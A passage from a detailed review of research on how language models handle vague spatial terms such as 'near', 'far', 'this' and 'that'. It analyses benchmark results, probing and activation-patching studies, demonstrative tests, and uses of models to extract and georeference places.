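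None of this explains why the models did so badly. To answer a question about Prescot and Todmorden, a model needs to know roughly where both towns are, and it needs a threshold for what counts as "close". A model that adapted "close" to the scale exactly as people do would still answer at random if it had never learned where Prescot is. The results from *GeoBenchmark* suggest that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem. Its false statements swapped "near" with "far" and "close" with "distant", so a model needed only a rough idea of the distance and the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model still got only 50 to 58% of the yes/no questions right for each of the four words.

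### How multiple choice fixes the threshold

The answer format affected the thresholds more than any characteristic of the models did. On multiple-choice questions, six of the eight models had a UK threshold between 43 and 45 kilometres, just below the researchers' boundary. On yes/no questions, the same models' thresholds ranged from 7.5 to 47.4 kilometres. Radouane and colleagues think the three wards offered as answers gave the models a reference for scale, and warn against interpreting the multiple-choice results as better spatial understanding.

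The warning is right, but the explanation may be simpler. A "close" question had one option within 47.76 kilometres and two beyond it. A "far" question had one option beyond and two within. Suppose that a model picks at random on 300 questions of each kind:

| | Picks within 47.76 km | Picks beyond 47.76 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 "close" questions | 100 | 200 |
| 300 "far" questions | 200 | 100 |

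For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers grouped the distances of the chosen wards by the word used in the question. Within 47.76 kilometres, "far" picks outnumber "close" picks by two to one, and beyond that distance the ratio is reversed. The curves for the two words therefore cross at about 47.76 kilometres, even though this model has no knowledge of distance and reverses the two words.

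The same thing happens at any accuracy except 50%, where both piles have the same mix and the curves could cross anywhere. The published figures fit this well. Judged against the researchers' boundary, the six models with thresholds of 43 to 45 kilometres got between 33% and 38% right, where guessing would give 33%. The other two, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Mistral-7B-v0.2, had thresholds of 28 and 56 kilometres and accuracies of 45% and 51%, the closest to 50%.

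In the United States, all eight multiple-choice thresholds were between 1,366 and 1,605 kilometres, again a little below the boundary. Calculating b from the multiple-choice thresholds gives 0.93 to 1.12. These values mostly reflect how the researchers selected the incorrect answer choices, although they would otherwise suggest excellent adaptation.

*GeoBenchmark* shows how a bias towards one answer can leave models answering almost at random. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B picked option A 54% of the time and the Mistral model 57%, although A was right for only a third of the questions. On yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered no 75% of the time, although the right answer was yes for half of them. This bias has nothing to do with geography, but a method that estimates distance thresholds from the answers will still produce a distance from it.

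### Places that are both close and far

Consistency is a better test of small models in one respect, because it can reveal contradictions without anyone deciding where "close" ends. If a model gives the same answer to the "close" question and the "far" question about two places, it gets exactly one of them right. The share of pairs for which it does this is therefore

2 × (accuracy − consistency)

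For UK wards, this was about 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, 69% for Qwen3-4B, 78% for Qwen3-8B and 98% for Qwen3-1.7B. Answering at random would give 50%.

Answering no to both questions can be consistent, since two wards 30 kilometres apart may be neither close nor far. Minock and Mollevik's database system has a middle zone for such cases. The published figures don't separate models that answered no twice from those that answered yes twice. Even so, if the middle zone covered 98% of the wards, neither word would be useful.

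The models might have given fewer contradictory answers if they had reasoned before answering. Radouane and colleagues tested this on their full set of questions, which also covered directions, borders and containment. On yes/no questions, reasoning first raised accuracy for seven of the eight models and consistency for all eight. Qwen3-8B improved the most, with accuracy rising from 48% to 62% and consistency from 11% to 41%. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning mostly lowered the scores, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%.

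The researchers judged reasoning largely ineffective and dropped it from their later tests. That is reasonable for multiple choice, but reasoning helped with yes/no questions, and only the yes/no thresholds could show adaptation to scale.

### Recognising a question about distance

Radouane and colleagues also used linear probes inside the models to sort questions into seven kinds: direction, distance, topology (borders and containment) and the four combinations of these. They trained and tested the probes on questions from a set of 14,000, which included negated versions.

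For Llama-3.1-8B and the four Qwen models, the probes sorted at least 99.95% of the questions correctly. In a harder test, a probe trained only on questions with "close", "within", "north" and "south" correctly sorted 80 to 83% of questions with "far", "borders", "east" and "west". This suggests that these models represent "close" and "far" as the same sort of word. When the questions were about wards in a different region, the probes got about 76% right.

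Whether a probe can recognise a question about distance has little bearing on the model's thresholds for "near" and "far". Such questions contain "close" or "far", so a probe can recognise them without any information about distances. Qwen3-0.6B scored 99.95% on this task, although it couldn't tell a close ward from a far one.

For the Mistral models, the probes sorted only 53 to 58% of the questions correctly, and the researchers conclude that these models have a limited capacity for abstraction. This conclusion is hard to believe, since a list of eight keywords would sort every question. The low scores may be due to how the probes were trained. The five other models all scored between 75.7% and 75.9% on the new region, which is also odd. Models of such different sizes would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something in the test questions was causing the errors.

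### Giving the models the distance and the threshold

The last test in the study required no geographic knowledge or interpretation of vague terms, only a comparison of two numbers. The prompt gave the coordinates of the two wards, the distance between them and the bearing. It also stated that the wards are close if the distance is no more than the threshold, and far otherwise.

It made almost no difference. Yes/no accuracy stayed around 50%, and no model gained more than 1.9 percentage points in accuracy or 3 in consistency on average. Qwen3-8B had the best result, answering 66.7% of the multiple-choice distance questions correctly, with a consistency of 44.7%.

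Radouane and colleagues conclude that these models don't connect spatial words with their numerical meaning. If a model can't apply a stated threshold to a stated distance, it either can't compare the numbers or can't do so within a one-word answer, which is a different problem from failing to adapt "close" to the scale. Its yes/no answers are therefore a poor way to reveal an unstated threshold. Larger models such as GPT-5.1 can do much harder calculations, so this failure probably doesn't extend to them.

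Every prompt the researchers describe included the rule. A prompt that gave the distance but no rule would have been a better test of whether the model adapts "close" to scale. If the prompt states that two wards are 30 kilometres apart, the model can answer without information about their locations, so its answer depends only on how it interprets "close".

### Comparing "near" with distances in miles

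In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) compared how a model continues a sentence with "near" and the same sentence with a distance in miles, instead of asking it yes/no questions. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024. For each of 249 British towns and cities, they wrote an unfinished sentence saying that the place is located "near the city of". They then replaced "near" with each of 20 distances, from "five miles from" to "a thousand miles from".

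Activation patching takes three steps:

1. Run the "near" sentence through the model and save its activations.
2. Run the sentence with the distance and record the probabilities of the next word.
3. Run the sentence with the distance again, but replace the activations for one word, in five neighbouring layers, with those saved from the "near" sentence. Record the probabilities again.

The researchers measured how different each set of probabilities was from the set for "near", using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets are identical. The effect of the patch is

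effect = divergence before the patch − divergence after it

A positive effect means the patch made the model continue the sentence more as if the sentence had said "near". The model probably processes the distance where patching has this effect.

Patching had the strongest effect at the end of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", in the model's early layers. The effect was weaker and more spread out at "miles from". De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the patch disrupts the number, so the model relies on "near". They acknowledge that the two sentences don't line up, because "near" is a single piece of text and "two hundred miles from" is several. The activations that replaced those for "hundred" may therefore have come from "the" rather than "near".

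The effect was larger for longer distances, especially those in the hundreds of miles. This makes sense if the model takes "near" to mean a short distance, because its continuation after "six hundred miles from" should then differ more from its continuation after "near", leaving more for the patch to change. But "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" had weaker effects than the distances around them. Before patching, the model's continuations for these two distances were already more like its continuation for "near".

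De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model may not take these round numbers literally, or that it may be using "near" at a different geographic scale. The first explanation is more plausible for "a thousand miles". Great Britain is only about 600 miles from end to end, so no British town is a thousand miles from a British city, but people often say "a thousand miles away" to mean a long way off. The second explanation would be evidence of scale adaptation, but the experiment can't test it because every sentence began with "In the United Kingdom". If the sentences had begun with "In Leicester" or "In Europe", the researchers could have checked whether the distance most like "near" changed with the scale. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

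### Larger models

Nobody appears to have measured whether the large models of 2025 and 2026 adjust "near" and "far" to scale. The closest results come from questions about pictures. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) checks whether seven models that accept images can answer "Is the object close to you as the speaker?" OpenAI's GPT-4o got 91% right, Meta's Llama-4-Scout 99% and Google's Gemma-3 100%. Even the open models with 4 billion parameters got every question right.

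These scores are far above those for English wards. The obvious difference is that the models were shown the objects and didn't have to recall where anything was. So models similar in size to those Radouane and colleagues tested can use "close" correctly when they don't need to recall geography. But the check didn't vary the scale, so a model could pass it with a fixed threshold for "close".

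## "This" and "that" across a table

Someone who asks for "this cup" rather than "that cup" usually means the closer one. Linguists call "this" a proximal demonstrative, used for things near the speaker, and "that" a distal demonstrative, used for things away from the speaker. They resemble "near" and "far", except that the reference object is normally the speaker, so a listener has to take the speaker's point of view. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tested language models on this contrast with short written scenes about two people at opposite ends of a table. They conclude that language models don't understand it. Their figures support this conclusion for some of the models, but not for GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

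### How people use the words at a real table

In *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints*, Coventry, Gudde and colleagues (2023) tested 874 speakers of 29 languages. Participants, who thought the study was about memory, sat at a table over three metres long, pointed at coloured shapes and named each in three words, such as "this red circle". In every language, people used their equivalent of "this" mainly for things they could reach. On average, 74% of its uses were for shapes within 50 centimetres, 18% for shapes about a metre and a half away and 8% for shapes nearly three metres away. In earlier experiments, people holding a tool extended "this" to whatever the tool could reach, so how far "this" extends depends on what the speaker can act on.

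"That" is less clear-cut, because English speakers can use it at any distance. In the same experiment, English speakers said "that" for 28% of the shapes within reach when the experimenter sat beside the speaker, and for 35% when the experimenter sat opposite (Gudde, Collier and Coventry, 2026, *Spatial Demonstratives and Perspective Taking in English and Japanese*).

Speakers also sometimes adopt the listener's point of view. In a new version of the experiment, participants and experimenter took turns placing the shapes. English speakers used "this" for 11% of the shapes at the far end when the experimenter sat there, compared with 6% when the experimenter sat beside them. The effect was much larger in Japanese, which has a word, *sono*, that can mean "near you". The share of *sono* rose from 9% to 44%.

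### One scene, four instructions

In one of Wang and colleagues' scenes, Ava and Irie stand at the two ends of a long table with three plates of fruit on it. The question tells the reader "You are Ava." One of the two says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit". The text continues "Done!" and asks which fruit is left: the one near Ava, the one near Irie, the one in the middle, or all of the above. Readers can choose more than one answer. These are the most natural readings:

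| Instruction | Plate that is gone | Plates left |
|---|---|---|
| Ava (you): "Eat this plate" | Ava's | Irie's and the middle one |
| Ava (you): "Eat that plate" | Irie's | Ava's and the middle one |
| Irie: "Eat this plate" | Irie's | Ava's and the middle one |
| Irie: "Eat that plate" | Ava's | Irie's and the middle one |

"That plate" could also be the middle one. Because the context allows several readings, Wang and colleagues compared the models with people rather than setting correct answers. They wrote five such scenes, all about the size of a table or a bench, so the test can't show whether a threshold changes with scale.

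In total, 320 native speakers of English or Chinese gave 6,400 answers. Each person saw only one type of wording, so the results for "this" and "that" without a possessive come from 40 English speakers and 40 Chinese speakers, who together gave 1,600 answers. The others saw "my plate" and "your plate", or combinations such as "this plate of mine".

### Why English and Chinese speakers differed

The table shows how often people gave the natural answer, and how often they gave the one in which the plate at the opposite end is gone:

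| Instruction | English: natural | English: opposite | Chinese: natural | Chinese: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You: "this" | 76.5% | 17.5% | 84.5% | 10.5% |
| You: "that" | 81.5% | 18.5% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Other person: "this" | 62.5% | 37.0% | 86.0% | 9.5% |
| Other person: "that" | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% |

(The paper's text swaps the two answers for "that" spoken by oneself, but its own calculation of how symmetrical the answers are agrees with its table.)

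English speakers had more trouble when the other person was speaking. Over a third treated Irie's "this" as if Ava had said it. Chinese speakers switched viewpoint easily but were split over *nà*, the word for "that". Wang and colleagues relate this to an older theory that English speakers favour precision while Chinese speakers rely more on shared context. They also suggest that English demonstratives centre on the speaker and Chinese ones depend more on the other person. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

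The answers for "my" and "your" suggest that some of the English difficulty had nothing to do with demonstratives. When Irie said "my plate", 18.5% of the English answers were that Ava's plate was gone, compared with 2% of the Chinese ones. Since "my plate" can't mean the listener's plate in either language, the readers who gave this answer had probably lost track of who was who. The two groups came from different survey websites, and one may have read more carefully.

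The Chinese split seems to come from *nà*, because it disappeared with "my" and "your". But it doesn't match how people talk at a real table. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compares models with the speakers in Coventry and colleagues' experiment, and its figures imply that Mandarin speakers used the word for "this" for about 95% of the shapes within reach. If people almost never call a reachable object *nà*, they shouldn't take "that plate" to mean the speaker's own plate nearly half the time. One possible reason for the mismatch is that nobody points in a written scene.

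### What the models answered

Wang and colleagues gave the questions to five models from 2025, ten times each. People chose "all of the above" in only 2 of the 1,600 answers. Qwen3 Max chose it in 76 to 84% of English cases, depending on the instruction, and GPT-5.1 in 20 to 46%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models don't treat near and far as mutually exclusive.

The other answers show a different pattern. The next table gives the English results, averaged over the four instructions. "Natural end" means that the plate at the speaker's end is gone after "this", or that the plate at the other end is gone after "that". It includes answers that mention the remaining end plate but omit the middle one.

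| | Natural end gone | Opposite end gone | Middle plate gone | All left | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 33% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 48% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 6.5% | 5% | 39% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 4.5% | 34% | 46% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| People | 71% | 27% | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |

(One row of the paper's figures for Qwen3 Max is shifted by a column, so some columns add up to more than 100%. This doesn't affect "all of the above".)

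GPT-5.1 and Gemini never removed the plate at the wrong end, whoever was speaking, while people did so in 27% of their answers. When Ava said "this", GPT-5.1 gave the majority human answer 72% of the time, and another 8% of its answers mentioned only Irie's plate. A model that didn't know the difference between "this" and "that" would have chosen the wrong end about as often as the right one. There were only five scenes, so the ten runs are partly repeats, but the result is the same for all four instructions.

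The researchers' conclusion fits DeepSeek and Qwen better. When Ava said "that plate", neither model ever gave the natural answer in English. DeepSeek often removed the middle plate, which is reasonable for "that" but not for Irie's "this", where it did so 44% of the time. The question asks what is left, and removing the middle plate leaves both end plates, so the answer "near Ava and near Irie" is coherent, though Wang and colleagues call it logically incoherent.

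### What "all of the above" means

"All of the above" implies that no plate is gone, which contradicts the story, but it doesn't imply that a plate is both near and far. A model might give this answer because it interprets the instruction as not yet carried out, despite the "Done!", or because it can't tell which plate the speaker means, so any of the three could still be there. The questions also put the object in curly brackets, as in "that plate of {fruit}", which looks like an unfilled template.

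Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that the models were only being cautious. They reply that a model which falls back on a safe answer has failed to recognise that the question is about "this" and "that". But a model can misunderstand the question and still know what "this" and "that" mean.

The questions with "my" and "your" help to separate these possibilities, because they tell the same story without requiring any judgment of distance. These are the average shares of "all of the above" in English:

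| | "this" / "that" | "my" / "your" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen3 Max | 80% | 9.5% |

Gemini chose it just as often when the question contained no "this" or "that", so its answers can't be evidence of trouble with those words. Something else about the task must have caused its errors. Qwen could follow the story when the question used "my" or "your", so a general tendency to treat everything as uneaten can't explain its 80%. Ambiguity about which plate the speaker meant can't fully explain it either. Qwen chose "all of the above" 12% of the time when Ava said "my plate", but 78% of the time when she said "this plate of mine", which identifies the plate just as well.

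The rates were also unstable. Gemini chose "all of the above" 7% of the time in a pilot and 47% in the main experiment, while GPT-5.1's rate fell from 68% to 31%. The pilot used the same prompt with 20 of the 80 English questions, and the main experiment's figures are averages over every type of wording. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. The models had to give a brief reason with each answer, and those reasons might help explain the answers, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

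### Adding "mine" or "yours"

Adding a matching pronoun brought some models' answers much closer to people's. When Ava said "that plate", Claude gave the majority human answer 34% of the time in English. With "that plate of yours", this rose to 80%, compared with 89.5% for people.

Wang and colleagues also tested phrases whose pronoun conflicts with the demonstrative, such as "this plate of yours" spoken by Ava. People mostly followed the pronoun, answering that the other person's plate was gone 77.5% of the time in English and 93% in Chinese. GPT-5.1 did the same 90% of the time in Chinese but only 18% in English, where it often chose "all of the above" instead.

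### Do models answer differently in Chinese?

According to Wang and colleagues, the models answer in much the same way in English and Chinese, and more like English speakers than Chinese speakers. Gemini's results were similar in the two languages. Its answers to the four instructions were natural, counting incomplete ones, 64%, 58%, 40% and 38% of the time in English, and 68%, 62%, 40% and 44% in Chinese. It showed no sign of the Chinese speakers' split over *nà*.

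The comparison with English speakers is weaker. Both Gemini and the English speakers gave fewer natural answers when the other person was speaking, but for different reasons. The English speakers often removed the plate at the wrong end, whereas Gemini mostly answered that all the plates remained.

Claude's answers did differ between languages, but in the opposite direction from people's. When Irie said "this plate" in English, Claude answered that Irie's plate was gone 62% of the time and that Ava's was gone 16% of the time. In Chinese, it never answered that the other person's plate was gone, and 60% of the time it answered that the reader's own plate was. It usually got "my plate" right in the same situation, so it could take the other person's point of view, but it didn't for the Chinese word for "this". This is probably the clearest failure of perspective-taking in the study, and it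 isn't visible in the averages over both words and all five models.

### Similar tests with pictures

Other studies have used pictures, which show the distances directly. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, two characters face each other across a table with four identical objects on it. The task is to choose what one of them would say, such as "I prefer this one" or "You prefer that one". People got 83% right, and the best of seven models, GPT-4o, got 70.2%. On a version with "mine" and "yours", people got 93%, and the best model, Llama-4-Scout, got 85.7%.

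Telling the top models to consider who was speaking and who owned what brought them close to human accuracy on "mine" and "yours". Similar instructions about distance helped little with "this" and "that", and the small improvement came mainly from fewer confusions between "I" and "you". The models kept confusing "this" with "that", so they had trouble with the demonstratives themselves.

Watanabe and colleagues imitated the real-table experiment with 60 computer-generated images of a disk on a desk, at 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres. They tested four open models in Japanese, Korean, English and Chinese, and most varied their choice of word with distance much less than people do. In Japanese, people moved from *kono* ("this") to *sono* to *ano* ("that") as the disk got further away, while each model favoured one word at every distance.

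The published scores suggest a similar pattern for two of the models in Chinese. Qwen3-VL 8B used "this" at all three distances, while the larger Qwen3-VL 32B nearly always used "that", so each resembled people at only one end of the desk. The 8B model did much better in English, where its choices at the two longer distances almost matched people's. The study used a single prompt and counted only images whose colour and shape the model had named correctly. That left 12 of the 60 images for Gemma 3 4B in Chinese.

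*This One or That One?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026), a companion study of models that accept images, reports the lowest scores. On questions that required a change of perspective, accuracy was about 1.8% in English and 2.3% in Chinese. Guessing among four single options would give 25%, although scoring questions in pairs or requiring two options would lower that. Scores so close to zero suggest a consistent habit, such as always answering from one's own side or always choosing "all of the above". These two habits would have very different implications for whether the models understand "this".

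## "Near" in rental listings, specimen records and map questions

Most of the tests so far used sentences that researchers wrote for them. People also use "near" when they advertise a flat or record where a plant grew, as Lake District writers did when they described their walks. Several studies have used language models to process such text. The writer has already decided what counts as near, so a model can often process the text without applying its own threshold. Models are therefore useful for studying how people use the word, but the results are weaker evidence of how the models themselves interpret it.

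### Reading 20,000 Airbnb listings

In *How close is "close"?* (2025), Shingleton and Basiri used language models to find the places that London hosts described as near their properties. Derungs and Purves had searched web text for the word "near", a method that misses other wordings and picks up uses unrelated to distance. A language model can avoid both problems. Each listing gives the property's location to within 150 metres, so the researchers could map, for example, all the properties that hosts described as near Baker Street.

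The best model they tried was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, but it took over a minute per listing, or about 15 days for all 20,000. They therefore used it to label 2,500 other listings and fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on those labels. The prompt was to list only named places, leave out the property's own area (as in "in Brixton") and add nothing that wasn't in the listing.

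Shingleton and Basiri checked the models against 100 listings labelled by hand, which mentioned nearby places 204 times. Precision is the share of the places a model listed that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct places that it found:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Invented places | Seconds per listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.697 | 0.485 | 12.0% | 9.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion, fine-tuned | 0.791 | 0.740 | 8.4% | 6.1 |
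| Student (8 billion, fine-tuned) | 0.827 | 0.775 | 9.4% | 5.2 |
| Teacher (70 billion) | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1.6% | 66.6 |

These figures imply that the student listed about 191 places, of which 158 were correct and 18 weren't in the listing. Models mostly invented places when the host hadn't mentioned any. They sometimes used the property's London location to suggest places that might be nearby.

To remove invented places, the researchers discarded any place whose name didn't roughly match some part of the listing. An exact match would have been too strict, because "Waterloo and Charing Cross stations" mentions Waterloo Station without containing that phrase. The filter cut the student's invented places to 1.1% and raised its precision to 0.893. But the researchers had used the same 100 listings to choose how close a match to require, so the filter may have worked less well on the other 20,000.

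Larger models scored lower on a similar task, but under much stricter scoring. *Assessing Performance in Extracting Topological, Direction and Distance Spatial Relations from Reddit* (Smith, Manley and Gould, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found spatial terms in posts about Leeds. For vague distance terms, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.59, while Gemini had 0.55 and 0.71. A model had to get both place names, the term, their order and the type of relation right. Two-thirds of the posts also contained no spatial relation, which gave the models more chances to report one that wasn't there. The scores therefore don't show that the small student is better than GPT-4o at finding spatial terms.

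### How far "near" reached in London

Hosts called 109 places near in at least 50 listings each. For each of these places, Shingleton and Basiri calculated how widely the properties were spread:

standard distance = √(average squared distance of the properties from their average position)

The spread was more than a kilometre for over 96% of the places. It was wider for whole districts, such as Camden and Canary Wharf, than for single landmarks, and widest for railway stations. Underground stations with more lines and passengers tended to have a wider spread. Accessibility by public transport accounted for 35% of the variation among stations and 23% among other places.

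Wimbledon and Richmond were exceptions. Each has only one Underground line and fairly few passengers, but properties described as "near" them were widely spread. Angel, also on one line, had a much smaller spread. Shingleton and Basiri suggest that this is because Wimbledon and Richmond are also large, well-known areas, and that an area's prominence and size can matter more than transport.

The size of the places alone could produce much of this difference, even if hosts always mean the same thing by "near". Suppose every host uses a threshold of one kilometre, measured from the edge of the place. Properties near a small landmark then fill a circle with a radius of one kilometre, and their standard distance is about 0.7 kilometres. Properties near a round district with a radius of three kilometres fill a ring between three and four kilometres from its centre, and their standard distance is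 about 3.5 kilometres. The same problem arose with Castlerigg and Keswick in the Lake District.

Properties described as near a station also tended to lie along the lines that serve it, which fits the idea that hosts think in travel time. But listings may cluster along Underground lines anyway, and the maps don't correct for this. The student may also have counted phrases such as "ten minutes by Tube from Bond Street", which would produce the same pattern. Shingleton and Basiri say their results are correlations and don't establish what causes hosts to call a place near.

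Hosts also have a reason to exaggerate how near things are. McKenzie and Hu (2017), in *The "Nearby" Exaggeration in Real Estate*, imagine a student in Washington, D.C., who finds a flat advertised as close to her college, the Lincoln Memorial and the National Arboretum. The last two are nearly eight kilometres apart. Brunila, Verma and McKenzie (2023), in *When Everything Is "Nearby"*, compared Airbnb listings in New York with guests' reviews and found that the listings systematically exaggerated how close things were. Shingleton and Basiri left out reviews because they doubted the data's quality, so they couldn't make the same comparison for London. Their distances show what hosts call near, which may be further than guests would accept.

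None of this tests the student model's own threshold for "near". If a host in Croydon wrote that a flat was near Big Ben, the student's task was to list Big Ben, however far away it was. The student's own threshold could show only in the places it invented, and the researchers removed most of those without measuring how far they were from the properties.

### Finding places that are missing from the map

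Old specimen records often use "near" to describe where something was collected. One plant was collected in 1971 near Cave Rock Tearooms, outside Christchurch in New Zealand. The tearooms aren't in any modern gazetteer, a list of place names with their locations. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026), in *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, estimate that about 2% of 13,746 descriptions from a New Zealand herbarium mention a place missing from modern gazetteers.

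They tried to locate these places by reversing the descriptions. If a specimen with known coordinates came from 1 kilometre east of a place, then the place is 1 kilometre west of the specimen. To measure the errors, they hid the coordinates of 365 places that are in the gazetteer, each mentioned in at least three descriptions, and compared three methods:

- **Deterministic:** Draw the area that each description allows, such as a circle around the specimen for "near", and take the centre of the overlap.
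- **Probabilistic:** Score every possible location by how well it fits each description, add up the scores and take the highest.
- **Language model:** Give GPT-5.1 the descriptions and the specimens' coordinates, and ask where the place is.

For the probabilistic method, let *d* be the distance in kilometres from the specimen to the possible location, and *a* the angle in degrees by which its direction is wrong. The scores are:

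- "near": −*d* / 14
- "east of": −*a*² / (2 × 47²)
- "1 km east of": −*a*² / (2 × 47²) − (*d* − 1)² / (2 × 4²)

The researchers took these constants from a separate set of descriptions. In 90% of the descriptions that used "near" or a similar term, the specimen was within 14 kilometres of the place.

"Kolombo" replaced each place's name in the prompt so that GPT-5.1 couldn't simply recall the location. Other names remained, so the model could still have used its knowledge of the area, despite instructions not to.

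The table gives the median error in kilometres, with the mean in brackets. "Proximity" covers "near" and all other terms that give no compass direction:

| Relations in the descriptions | Deterministic | Probabilistic | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity only | 1.56 (6.87) | 1.09 (7.33) | 1.32 (7.48) |
| Direction and proximity | 2.25 (35.01) | 1.58 (8.85) | 1.94 (7.98) |
| Direction, distance and proximity | 1.57 (33.71) | 1.47 (2.73) | 1.82 (2.81) |
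| Direction and distance | 2.39 (4.02) | 0.74 (7.60) | 2.02 (2.59) |
| Direction only | 2.30 (10.02) | 5.25 (34.58) | 1.41 (6.46) |
| All places | 1.72 (9.19) | 1.43 (8.95) | 1.80 (5.89) |

The deterministic method gave no answer for 108 of the 365 places because the areas didn't overlap. The other two methods always gave one. The probabilistic method was within a kilometre for 36% of places, and GPT-5.1 for 28%, or 31% when the prompt didn't ask for its reasoning.

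### Where GPT-5.1 gains and loses

With proximity terms alone, the best location doesn't depend on what distance counts as "near". Each score is −*d*/14, so the total is highest where the sum of the distances to the specimens is smallest, and this would still be true if 14 were replaced with 5 or 50. GPT-5.1 could also do well by choosing a point in the middle of the specimens, so its median error of 1.32 kilometres isn't evidence that it uses a sensible threshold for "near".

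GPT-5.1's clearest advantage is with directions alone. Suppose two specimens are 2 kilometres apart, one due north of the other, and both are "east of" the unknown place. A point 2 kilometres west of the midpoint between them is about 27 degrees off due west from each specimen. A point 50 kilometres west is only about 1 degree off and gets a better score. The formula for "east of" doesn't limit distance, so the probabilistic method can put the place far away. GPT-5.1's much smaller errors suggest that it assumes, as a reader would, that a place used as a landmark is not too far away. Adding a weak "near" score to every direction would give the probabilistic method the same assumption.

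This probably explains most of GPT-5.1's lower mean error. Fernando and colleagues attribute it to the model's tendency to rely on descriptions that agree and ignore the rest. But when the descriptions include proximity terms, the two methods' mean errors differ by less than a kilometre.

GPT-5.1 loses precision when it doesn't use all the information. In the one answer that the paper prints in full, the hidden place was Kauangaroa, and there were three descriptions:

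- "Near Fordell at Kolombo"
- "1 km east of Kolombo, Whangaehu River"
- "Whangaehu River catchment west of Kolombo"

GPT-5.1 put Kolombo almost exactly where the first specimen came from, about 1.1 kilometres from the true location. (The paper gives the error as 0.8 kilometres, but this doesn't match the printed coordinates.) Going 1 kilometre west from the second specimen would have given an error of about 0.3 kilometres, but GPT-5.1 used the second specimen's description only to check which side Kolombo was on. The model didn't combine distances and directions accurately here, although Fernando and colleagues say it does, and it may do so elsewhere.

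All the errors may also be too low, because museum staff may have worked out some of the older coordinates from the descriptions. If they placed a specimen "near Kauangaroa" at Kauangaroa itself, finding Kauangaroa from the specimen would be easy.

### Adding a picture of the map

The more common task is to locate the specimen from places already on the map. Wijegunarathna (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing*, gave GPT-4o a map divided into labelled squares and asked which square a description referred to. The average error for 25 specimens from New Zealand was 1.03 kilometres, compared with 10.12 kilometres for the best text-only method, ChatGPT with web access.

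A map helps a model interpret nearness because it shows the outlines of features such as lakes. One specimen came from the north-east shore of Lake Wairarapa, about 400 metres from the water, and GPT-4o chose the right square. A single pair of coordinates for the lake wouldn't have shown where the shore was. Another specimen came from "near low point in ridge", but the map had no contour lines, so GPT-4o couldn't identify the low point.

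However, every map already showed the right area, and the researchers zoomed in on some by hand, whereas the text-only models had to find the area first. Part of the improvement must come from this help.

### Testing every acceptable threshold

When someone asks a map assistant "Is the hostel near the station?", the assistant can't rely on a writer's choice of words, so it has to apply a threshold or say that the answer depends on one. Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, describes a program that checks a language model's reasoning and can report that an answer depends on a threshold.

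DATUM uses a language model to translate the question and the reasoning into precise statements, each with the quoted words it came from. A separate part of the program, with no language model, then recalculates the statements from the map data. If a word has several acceptable meanings, DATUM checks the conclusion under each one, a method called supervaluation that Minock and Mollevik's database system also used for "near" and "far". If the results differ, DATUM labels the conclusion contingent and lists the meanings under which it holds.

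The meanings come from a list that people write in advance. Wang's list covers "nearest", which can mean nearest in a straight line or first in a sorted list, but it has no thresholds for "near". If someone added thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 kilometres for hostels, the question about the station would go like this:

1. The language model translates "The hostel is near the station" into "The distance from the hostel to the station is at most *T*".
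2. DATUM makes three copies of the statement, with *T* set to 0.5, 1 and 2 kilometres.
3. It calculates the distance from the coordinates and checks each copy.
4. It combines the three results.

| Distance to the station | *T* = 0.5 km | *T* = 1 km | *T* = 2 km | Verdict on "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km | true | true | true | accept |
| 1.2 km | false | false | true | contingent |
| 3.5 km | false | false | false | reject |

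Only the smallest and largest thresholds affect the verdict, since anything within 0.5 kilometres is near on every threshold and anything beyond 2 kilometres is near on none. The method can also settle statements that combine vague claims. "If the hostel at 1.2 kilometres is near, so is the one at 0.3" is true on every threshold, even though it is unsettled whether the first hostel is near.

The thresholds are difficult to choose. The range from 0.5 to 2 kilometres might suit hostels in a city, but it would be useless for towns in a country. People would have to write a range for each kind of scene, or a language model would have to suggest one. If the model suggested a range that didn't fit the scale, DATUM would repeat the error, because the checker would apply the range as given.

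### How well DATUM worked

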